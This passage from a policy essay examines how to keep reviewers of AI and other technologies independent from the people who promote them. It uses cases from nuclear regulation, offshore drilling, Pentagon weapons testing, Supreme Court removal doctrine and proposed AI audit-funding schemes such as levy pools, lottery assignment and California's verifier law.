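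The comparison also doesn't show that the American center was lenient. The British institute has almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff. (ABC News puts the budget gap at about eight to one, presumably because it doesn't count the American center's loan.) A smaller team with less time would find fewer vulnerabilities even if it was impartial, and some of its findings may have stayed private.

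The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. This makes it harder to argue that the American center will review AI less critically just because its leaders move closer to the president. Two bodies are too few to show what keeps a reviewer critical, but the British institute has much more money and still publishes its research.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, was set up both to support the development and use of AI in Europe and to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Unlike the American and British testers, it has legal power over the companies, so a developer that dislikes a finding can't just stop cooperating. The office can demand information and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or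 €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act let the Commission start enforcing these rules only in August 2026, so it's too early to say much about bias in either direction. If the office is biased, it may not favor the whole industry, because most of the leading developers it oversees are American, while the companies it most wants to help are European. Its promotional duty could make it lenient with a French start-up and strict with OpenAI, but fear of American trade retaliation could have the opposite effect.

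### The case for combining the jobs

There are good reasons to let the same people promote and review AI. Few officials understand the technology well, and a small agency that finds one who does may not find a second. Splitting the jobs could leave the reviewing to someone who can't tell a serious flaw from a harmless one.

Combining the jobs also helps the reviewer learn about projects. Suppose an agency's staff start 100 seriously flawed AI projects. An outside reviewer would stop 90 percent of those it saw, but staff avoid it, so it sees only half of them and stops 45. The Chief AI Officer, who helps staff get money and data, hears about 90 of the projects. The officer is a little lenient and stops only 60 percent of those, but that is still 54. The outside reviewer would have to see more than 60 of the 100 projects to stop more than the officer does.

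This argument is weaker if outsiders can see the projects without relying on anyone's goodwill. Both memos require most agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses, so an outside reviewer could work through the list. But the reviewer would still learn about most projects later than an insider would, and later changes cost more.

Speed matters because delay can also hurt people. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help doctors find nodules in lung cancer screening, according to the White House. If a reviewer delays such a tool for a year, some patients may be diagnosed later, and they will probably never know why. A reviewer whose only duty is to prevent harm from AI has little reason to consider those patients, while an officer responsible for both the benefits and the risks at least has a reason to weigh them against each other, as an overseer should under the approval rule.

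People are also more likely to listen to a reviewer who has been useful to them. An officer who got a team its data last year may be able to persuade it to postpone a launch in one friendly conversation, while an outsider might need a formal order. The White House has a similar reason for moving the center's officials, and the dispute over Anthropic's models supports it. The center had some of the best technical experts in Washington and had tested the technology, yet its results hardly affected the decision. Advisers who worked alongside the president's staff might have had more influence. But the move will help only if the officials can give that staff bad news about a favored company without losing their jobs, and what happened to Burns gives them reason to doubt that they can.

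## Moving review into a separate body

Structural separation means placing review in a body with its own budget, leadership and reporting line, so that reviewers can criticize a favored program without losing their jobs. The U.S. government has tried versions of this for nuclear reactors, offshore drilling and weapons. In each case, some of the old pressure on reviewers remained or later returned.

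### The parts of separation

| Part | What it protects | How someone can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Own budget line | The amount of review, since the program's managers can't cut it after a bad finding | Cut the budget one level higher up |
| Protected leadership | The head's willingness to sign an adverse report | Leave the post empty, or fill it with a supporter of the program |
| Direct report to the legislature | The wording of the findings, which no official can soften on the way | Classify the report or send it late |
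| Power to demand data | The reviewer's knowledge of the program | Leave the data with a contractor, or never collect them |
| Power to publish | Outsiders' ability to check both the program and the reviewer | Take the reports off the website |
| No share in the program's success | The reviewer's motives | Set deadlines that make approval the easiest way to finish |

Separation doesn't require the power to stop the program, since a body can have all six parts and still only give advice. In the United States, a reviewer may now have to choose, for legal reasons, between having the power to stop programs and having protected leaders.

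Each part is of little use without the others. For example, a reviewer with a legal right to every record but only two employees won't read many of those records.

### Why two regulators can be harder to buy than one

In Laffont and Tirole's theory, a firm rewards an agency for keeping quiet about what it knows. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, asked whether splitting that knowledge between two regulators helps. A single regulator with all the information knows what its silence is worth to the firm, but if two regulators each have only some of it, neither can be sure that its silence is worth anything, because the other may reveal what the firm wants hidden.

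In a much simplified version, a firm has two secrets. It gains 12 if Congress learns neither and nothing if Congress learns either one. A search for each secret succeeds half the time. As before, the firm has to spend 1.5 to give a regulator something worth 1.

A single regulator who looks for both secrets finds at least one 75 percent of the time. The firm then gains 12 if the regulator stays silent and can offer up to 8 for that silence, so Congress has to pay 8 for a report that reveals what the regulator found. Congress therefore expects to pay 0.75 × 8 = 6.

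Now suppose each secret goes to a different regulator, and neither the firm nor either regulator knows what the other regulator has found. A regulator who finds something expects the other to find and report something half the time. A regulator's silence is therefore worth only 6 to the firm, which can offer at most 4. Congress pays 4 for each report and expects one report on average, so its expected cost falls from 6 to 4.

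The saving disappears if the two regulators can agree to keep quiet. Congress then has to offer each of them 6 and pays as much as it would have paid the single regulator. Two offices whose staff share a building and a career ladder might well reach such an understanding without discussing it.

Separation also has drawbacks. Two bodies have to learn the same technology, and the firm has to answer the same questions twice. Scarce experts are spread more thinly, and each office may assume that the other is covering a risk. The numbers above don't include these drawbacks, so the theory shows only that separation has a benefit, not whether the benefit outweighs them.

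### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission after 1974

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, it was, on paper, thoroughly separate from the industry it regulated. It did not build or promote reactors. Its five commissioners served fixed terms, no more than three could come from one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

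But many of the staff came from the Atomic Energy Commission and brought their habits with them. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny reported that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

The problem persisted in 2001, when the NRC's staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. They drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection by the end of the year, but the owner wanted more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a layer less than half an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the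 delay largely to spare the owner money.

Nobody at the NRC had a duty to promote nuclear power by then. But Congress had replaced one funding tie with another, because reactor owners have paid most or all of the agency's budget through fees since 1990. The fees probably don't explain Davis-Besse, though, because a plant owes its yearly fee even while it is shut down. A more likely explanation is that people who talk to plant owners every week come to take the owners' costs seriously.

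More recent critics mostly complain that the NRC is too cautious. President Trump's May 2025 executive order says that of the reactors the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978, 133 were completed, while only two of those the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The comparison is unfair to the agency, since utilities had already stopped ordering reactors as demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose. But the complaint is probably partly right, because the NRC gets blamed for accidents and gets no credit for clean electricity. It also charges applicants by the hour, so it has little financial reason to hurry.

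Congress responded in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation doesn't unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. The new mission statement, from January 2025, includes "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. Trump's order then required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he fired a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.

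The 2024 law on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mission is easy to defend, because an overseer should weigh the benefits of what it might block. The law doesn't recreate the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed reactors itself. The deadline for licensing decisions is more worrying, because drug approvals cluster just before the FDA's deadlines. The firing of a commissioner also undid one of the main protections Congress created in 1974. The legal separation lasted about 50 years, and politics eroded it more than industry money did.

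### The offshore regulators after 2010

When the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service, it moved royalty collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later it divided the rest into one bureau for leasing and another for safety, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. This answered the objection that the same managers had been both leasing the seabed and enforcing safety rules there.

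In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses. The bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and it had no criteria for using its enforcement tools. In 2021 GAO found that the bureau generally didn't require underwater inspections of about 8,600 miles of active pipelines in the Gulf of Mexico.

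Splitting an agency doesn't fix these failures of management and expertise, and may make them worse for a few years while everyone works out who does what. GAO's findings don't show that the old agency would have done better, and nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents the split prevented.

The split was also partial, because it separated inspectors from the leasing staff but left both under the same politicians. Both bureaus stayed in the Interior Department and answered to a secretary responsible for energy production. The safety bureau tightened its blowout-prevention rules in 2016, then relaxed some of them in 2019 under a president who wanted more drilling.

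### The Pentagon's test office

The military services want the weapons they have spent years developing, so they aren't ideal judges of whether the weapons work. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation inside the Pentagon to check whether they do. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for it, according to an August 2026 letter from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They trace the vote to scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which had failed tests.

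The office has most of the features of a separate review body. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The president can fire the director but has to give Congress the reasons. The director can have observers at operational tests and has access to all the department's records and data. To keep the office from evaluating its own work, the director can't take charge of developmental testing, which helps engineers improve a weapon while they are still designing it.

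The office can also delay a program. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major weapon from going beyond a small first production run until it has been through operational testing. Contractors who helped develop a weapon can't help set the criteria for evaluating it. But the director can't cancel a program, and the Pentagon may still buy a weapon that does badly in testing.

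Until 1993 the law required the director to report to the defense secretary personally, without anyone else's review. Congress deleted that requirement, and a year later it added a weaker provision that lets the director share his views with the secretary without another official's approval.

The office's work now includes AI. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued the office's manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testing these systems requires scarce expertise and probably has to be repeated, because a software update can change how a system behaves.

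On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth also ended contractor support and promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

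| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, in the Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |

These figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Counts of the office's earlier size vary. Military Times gives 82 civilians in a staff of 94, while the letter from Congress gives 126 civilian posts. The office also oversaw fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. That works out to about three programs per civilian post before the order, nearly six just after it, and about four by January.

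Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, including some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented flaws. They also lost access to test data for about two months. The law entitled the director to the data, but a nonprofit contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed them, and work on its contract had stopped. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who had helped it deal on more equal terms with the generals and admirals in charge of weapons programs.

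New weapons can also escape the office's oversight. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route to the field. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of these projects.

This evidence relies heavily on what the remaining staff told GAO, and people in a shrunken office have a reason to say it's too small. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it hasn't identified a weapon that failed because of the cuts. Such failures might take years to appear and would be harder to notice with fewer testers.

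In December 2025 Congress required the defense secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. It also protected several of the office's programs, including its cyber program, until September 2027. The number of posts had partly recovered by January, though it isn't clear that the law caused the recovery.

By the end of July 2026, the office's website no longer offered any of its unclassified annual reports, according to the letter, which argues that Congress always meant the public to have them. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* describes the dispute (Terrill (2026)). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies online (POGO (2026)), but it can do that only for reports that have already been released.

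Very few reviewers anywhere have had stronger legal powers than this one. Most of those powers remained in law after May 2025, but the secretary controlled the staff, contracts, offices and website.

### What the Supreme Court now allows

Until recently, the United States usually protected a reviewer's leaders by putting them on an independent commission like the NRC, whose members the president could fire only for cause. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) seems to have ended this protection for most regulators.

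In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of wrongdoing. The law allowed removal only for cause, a restriction the Supreme Court had upheld in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

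The Court sided with Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it has to answer to him, and that the president can't control people he can't fire. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court counts all of this as executive power. It overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

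Roberts also wrote in the opinion that agencies free of the president often just become more subservient to Congress. That matters for oversight because Congress may itself favor the program under review. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, for example, spent years demanding more reactors.

The decision leaves several things open:

- Congress may still create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. The Court contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which may merely help Congress to legislate.
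- The Federal Reserve may be a special case because of its history. On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's removal of a Fed governor, in what the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls a narrow ruling.
- The Court didn't decide on specialized courts such as the Tax Court.
- It also didn't settle the position of lower-ranking officers and civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The law professor Gillian Metzger, quoted in the ABA Journal, called some of the language "exceptionally broad."

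A federal body that can order a company to stop selling an AI model is almost certainly exercising executive power, so the president can fire whoever runs it. A body that only tests models and reports the results to Congress is much more likely to keep leaders who are protected from removal. GAO already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't remove him.

Congress could therefore split the work. A test office in the legislative branch would measure the risks and publish them, and an official who answers to the president would decide whether to halt a model. The president could still disregard the office's findings, but the public would know that he had. Congress would have to give the office a way to get information from unwilling companies, which would probably challenge it in court.

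The Congressional Research Service lists other tools, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners, or votes from both parties, before an agency can act. The effect of these rules depends on who needs the agency to act. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four members present, and the president fires two and doesn't replace them. The remaining three can't act, so companies can't launch if they need the commission's approval, but the commission can't stop them if they may launch unless it objects.

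### A reviewer for a benefits-fraud model

Reviewing the government's own AI is easier in one respect, because a department can be ordered to hand over its records. Suppose a federal department that pays disability benefits uses a model to accuse 2,000 people of fraud each month. Its fraud division runs the model and takes credit for the money recovered, much as in Michigan.

| Question | Arrangement |
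|---|---|
| Where does the reviewer sit? | In the office of the department's inspector general, who already has access to records and reports to Congress |
| Who pays? | Congress, through a separate line fixed for three years. Penalties go to the Treasury |
| Who can stop the model? | The model stops sending accusations if the reviewer finds that more than 10 percent are wrong, unless the department's deputy head signs a decision to continue and sends it to Congress |
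| Who hears appeals? | Judges who don't answer to the fraud division. Nobody has to pay until they rule |

Each month the reviewer picks 200 of the 2,000 cases at random and investigates them from scratch. If 30 of those accusations turn out to be false, the error rate in the sample is 15 percent, and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 10 and 20 percent. That would mean about 300 people a month are being falsely accused, so use of the model has to stop or somebody senior has to take the blame for continuing it.

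Appeals alone wouldn't reveal this. If one in 20 falsely accused people appeals, the department loses 15 appeals a month and may conclude that fewer than 1 percent of its accusations are wrong.

The work isn't expensive. At three hours per case, 200 cases take 600 hours, or about a month's work for four full-time investigators. But if the department cut the reviewer's staff by three-quarters, roughly what happened at the Pentagon's test office, the sample would shrink to 50. If the measured error rate were still 15 percent, the plausible range for the true rate would be about 5 to 25 percent. The reviewer could no longer show that the model is over the limit, even with all its legal powers intact. The budget therefore needs to be fixed in advance.

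Paying the reviewer a fixed sum keeps its funding from depending on the model. A set amount for each case the model flags would let the reviewer's budget keep up with its work, but the reviewer would lose money whenever the model stopped.

The reviewer should also publish how much real fraud the model catches. Otherwise people will blame the reviewer for false accusations but never for missed fraud, and it may become too strict, as critics say the NRC did. The law should cover any accusation that relies on software, so the fraud division can't avoid review by calling the model's output a "recommendation."

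The inspector general is the weakest point because the president can fire inspectors general, and Trump fired about 17 in January 2025. Sending each month's raw results to both GAO and the department at the same time would help, because a new inspector general couldn't withdraw them.

### Bills for a federal AI testing body

The bills in Congress would mostly give the existing testing center a basis in law and do much less to separate it from the people who promote AI.

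The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from two Republicans and two Democrats, would put the center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. Licensed private organizations would audit AI developers, and the center would analyze their reports.

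| | Pentagon test office | Senate bill's AI center | House draft's AI center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Defense Department | Standards institute in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, whose secretary appoints the director |
| Information for its reviews | All of the department's records and data | Public or volunteered | Public or volunteered, plus the audit reports |
| Promotional duties | None | Identify techniques that promote AI development | Speed up the secure innovation and adoption of AI |

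The House draft would give the center a dual mandate in law, both to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI and to measure and reduce AI's risks to national security. The word "secure" qualifies the first purpose somewhat, and the center might do both jobs well, but its director would owe the job to a secretary whose main concern is American business. The audit reports are the draft's best feature for keeping review separate, because they would give the center information that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

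Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a tougher bill in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over information on request, with large daily fines for those who refuse. This would fix the access problem. But the department's laboratories develop and use a lot of AI, and the department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional functions.

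Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set a classified standard for AI models' hacking abilities and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The article proposes that federally funded research centers do the assessments instead, since they can't take money from AI developers. These centers would be a good check on the NSA's technical errors, but they depend heavily on the department that funds them. One center the article suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses, supported the Pentagon's test office until a single memo ended that support.

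Any of these bills that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Its sponsors could then remove the promotional duties at no cost.

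## Changing who pays and who assigns the reviewer

Congress can fund a government test office, but private firms and nonprofits will probably do most reviews of AI companies, and someone has to pay them. Changing who pays is the obvious reform, though it may not be the most important one. A company that hires its own auditor funds the review, but it also picks the reviewer, sets the scope and controls what the public may read.

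### Four decisions in one contract

| Decision | What a company can do with it | What improves if someone neutral decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who funds the review | Pay too little for thorough work, or pay late after a bad draft | The reviewer can afford the tests that matter |
| Who picks the reviewer | Replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one | A favorable report no longer brings in more work |
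| Who sets the scope | Leave out the riskiest system | The reviewer looks where problems are likely |
| Who may publish | Keep a bad report confidential | Readers see the bad reports as well as the good ones |

The renewal incentive comes mostly from who chooses the reviewer. In the earlier example, approval was worth 2 to the reviewer because the company decided whether to renew. If a neutral fund pays the bill but the company still picks the reviewer, approval is still worth 2. If a lottery picks the reviewer and the company pays a fixed bill, approval is worth nothing, because the report doesn't affect who gets the next job.

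A company's money can be fairly harmless if the company has no say in how it is spent. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo an outside review, and the firm pays even when the regulator appoints the reviewer. But the source of the money may still have some influence. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers on a flat fee favored whichever side they worked for, so it's probably better if the fund pays reviewers and they think of it as their client.

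Scope and publication need their own rules, because a company that controls them can limit what the public learns even if it doesn't choose the reviewer. Suppose a lottery assigns an honest reviewer to an AI system with ten serious flaws. If the company's scope covers six of them, the reviewer finds five of those, and the company keeps two out of the report as confidential, the public learns about only three.

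*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites some evidence from medicine, a study of large, publicly funded heart-disease trials. Before researchers had to register their trials in advance, 57 percent of the trials reported positive results, compared with 8 percent afterwards. Improvements in existing treatments might explain some of the drop, since they would have made it harder to show a benefit from new ones. But public money paid for the trials in both periods, so a change of funder can't explain the drop.

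### A levy pool

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited organization pay, including industry levies, pools run by regulators, and payment by insurers or business customers. They don't recommend any of these options yet, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

In a levy pool, AI companies pay into a fund and a neutral administrator spends it on reviews. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that companies contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. That would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, about what a big listed company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none grows too close to one company.

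Because this plan is voluntary, a company that dislikes a review can stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board's first six years, and the trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts. This protects members from losing their pay over one unwelcome decision, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust from time to time.

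Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want the law to make companies pay. Their system would work roughly like this:

1. An oversight body decides which reviewers are qualified, and for what kinds of work.
2. Companies pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale.
3. Qualified reviewers submit plans for a particular review, and an independent committee chooses among them.
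4. The company can object that a reviewer has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose the replacement.
5. The fund's administrator pays the reviewer for reaching agreed milestones, such as delivering the evidence.

A reviewer would earn nothing extra for a favorable result. Nor would a reviewer earn more for finding more failures, because that would be a reason to exaggerate small ones. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and incident inquiries, which neither the companies nor the original reviewer could veto. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organizations that work on AI evaluation, so some of them might benefit from such a fund.

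A levy pool can also create a funding tie. If companies pay 0.1 percent of their sales, and a harsh review costs one of them $5 billion in sales, the pool loses $5 million. That is much less than the company loses, but the administrator would still benefit when the industry grows. Setting the pool's budget first and then dividing the bill among the companies solves this, because a fall in sales changes each company's share but not the total.

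The main American precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had earned millions in consulting fees from the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the board's budget, about $400 million in 2025, and listed companies and brokers have to cover most of it through fees, so a company can't reduce the board's income by complaining about a strict inspection. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

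However, the fees fund inspections of auditors, while listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The board is therefore a good precedent for using a levy to check reviewers, but it hasn't tested whether a levy can replace payment by the company being audited.

A guaranteed income evidently doesn't guarantee a neutral body's independence, because its staff still have careers to think about and politicians can still put pressure on it. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million fine, partly because it had used confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, which it obtained through former board staff. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold the board into the SEC. The Senate dropped the idea and the board survived, but the SEC's chairman then asked the board's chair to resign.

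New York will fund its new AI office in a similar way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee compliance and receive incident reports. Large frontier developers will fund the office through "pro rata assessments," according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The office opened registration for developers in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

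If the office costs $10 million a year and five developers share the bill equally, each pays $2 million. If one shrinks below the law's threshold, the other four pay $2.5 million each and the office still gets its $10 million. But splitting the bill among so few companies gives each a good reason to lobby for a smaller office.

The assessments pay for the state's own staff, not for outside reviews. A proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill's sponsors could extend the assessments to cover those audits.

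### Assignment by lot or by a neutral body

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to companies. Companies that opt in would fund the clearinghouse through fees. The memo recommends private auditors under federal supervision partly because the Supreme Court has made it harder for Congress to create independent agencies.

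The clearinghouse may have the same problem, because a president who can fire its head can also influence which auditor reviews a company he likes. A public lottery among accredited auditors would help, because it would leave the head with little to decide.

Opt-in fees are a bigger weakness. Companies that expect to do well are the most likely to join, so the clearinghouse might end up reviewing mainly the careful ones. A government that already requires audits could fix this by accepting only those the clearinghouse assigns. Illinois, for example, could do so before its yearly audits begin in 2028.

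Random assignment was central to Gujarat's successful audit reform. But measuring chimney gases is fairly standard work, while an evaluator that is good at testing for hacking skills may know little about biology. The administrator would have to sort reviewers by expertise before drawing lots, which might leave only two or three to choose from. A company could then disqualify a strict reviewer by hiring it as a consultant and creating a conflict of interest, so the rules should bar accredited reviewers from such work.

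A plain lottery also gives a careless reviewer as much work as a careful one, so the administrator could weight the draw by accuracy. Suppose it has three reviewers and repeats some of their tests to see how accurate they were. It gives three tickets to the most accurate reviewer, two to the next and one to the least accurate. On average, the best reviewer then gets half of the work and the worst gets a sixth, so accuracy brings in business as leniency does under auditee-pays.

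In finance, Congress came close to having a board assign the reviewers. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating for a package of risky mortgages from one agency could try another. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker to change how agencies were chosen. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings, but a new board, made up mostly of investors, would have chosen which agency gave each complex security its first rating. The board could have used a lottery or a rotation, or given more work to agencies with better records.

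House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a study. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to set up an assignment system after the study, as it judged necessary or appropriate, unless it found that an alternative would serve the public better. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never adopted the plan.

There were real objections to the plan. Investors might treat a rating as government-approved and do less checking of their own. Agencies might stop competing on quality if they were assigned work regardless. Judging their accuracy also takes time, because a bond rated very safe may take years to default, if it ever does. The rating agencies also had good reason to oppose the plan, and the 2008 crisis was already receding by the time the SEC had to decide.

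None of these objections shows that assignment would have worked worse than letting banks choose. The plan was never tried, largely because Congress gave the SEC so much discretion. An AI law could avoid this by requiring assignment to start on a fixed date, perhaps for a tenth of audits at first. Selecting that tenth at random would also show whether companies get more favorable reports from auditors they choose themselves.

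The delay in judging accuracy should be a smaller problem for some AI reviews. If a reviewer reports that a model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with hacking, someone else can repeat the test next week. But a reviewer's conclusion that a company's safety culture is sound is harder to check.

### Payment by insurers

Brundage and colleagues think insurers would be "natural principals for auditing services" because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company, which may benefit from this idea.

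Boiler inspection in Germany offers an encouraging precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. According to Koivula and Tlaie, it grew into the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect cars, medical devices and other products there.

An AI insurer would sell liability coverage to a company, hire a reviewer and base the premium on the findings. This could work well for ordinary harms, such as a customer-service agent that issues wrong refunds. It would work much worse for disasters, because an insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it has to pay.

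Suppose an insurance policy covers up to $500 million, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. A review costing $1 million would halve that chance. The review would save society an expected $25 million a year, but it would save the insurer only $250,000, so the insurer wouldn't buy it.

Koivula and Tlaie say that insurance would need strong liability laws behind it. They are right, because an insurer won't pay to prevent harms its client can't be sued for. Insurers can also exclude AI from their policies, or compete for a big client by hiring a lenient reviewer. An insurer that finds a serious flaw might also keep it secret, because knowing more than its rivals lets it set better prices.

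### Payment by customers

Hospitals, banks and other large users could pay for reviews of the models they buy. They have good reason to want accurate reviews, but that may not be enough to get them to pay.

Suppose a review of a medical AI model costs $1 million and is worth $5,000 to each of the 1,000 hospitals that use the model. The review is worth $5 million in total, but no hospital will pay for it on its own. They could split the bill at $1,000 each, but any hospital can refuse and hope to read the report anyway. Rating agencies that sold their ratings to investors faced the same problem once photocopiers became common, and this is one popular explanation for why they began charging issuers.

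Keeping the report secret from hospitals that didn't pay would help fund it, but the public would learn less. Kalkar and colleagues point out that customers also rarely have access to the internal information a thorough review needs. Customers' interests are narrower than the public's. A hospital wants to know whether a model misreads scans, but it has much less reason to pay to find out whether the model helps criminals attack someone else's computers.

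A very large customer can avoid some of these problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, especially for health and defense. A government could refuse to buy a model without a review, choose the reviewer, and publish what it learns. But the officials who want to use the model shouldn't choose the reviewer, because they may prefer one who won't delay them.

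### Certified verifiers in California

California has regulated who can call themselves a verifier, but it lets companies choose and pay them. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which had passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and its final Senate vote 39 to 0 (LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026)). By 2028 a state agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks.

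The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organizations take money from the companies they assess "at reasonable market rates," but forbids them from accepting terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the results. They can't depend on the company for their operations or management, and they must report relevant changes in their funding each year. The agency must create a procedure for considering whether an organization should lose its designation over a conflict of interest.

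These rules ban paying a bonus for a clean report, but a company can still replace an organization that gives it an adverse one.

The state's label could even make a lenient verifier more harmful, because people will trust the verifier more. The agencies that gave risky mortgages top ratings before 2008 also had a government designation. Under SB 813, a court can consider an audit as evidence when someone sues over harm from an AI system, although the audit doesn't settle the case. This makes a favorable report more valuable to the company paying for it.

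Nobody has to use a verifier, and the law doesn't require verifiers to publish their findings. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and then bars unregistered people from doing certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, an auditor must give the company a signed report.

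OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed them, argued that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. That criticism is fair, but the law's few requirements also leave the agency room to write better rules. It could perhaps refuse to designate an organization that gets more than a fifth of its income from one company, or require companies to change verifiers every few years.

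Connecticut has gone further in one respect by creating a pilot program in May 2026 that lets the state itself select up to five organizations to assess AI systems against its own standards.

### Money from inside the project

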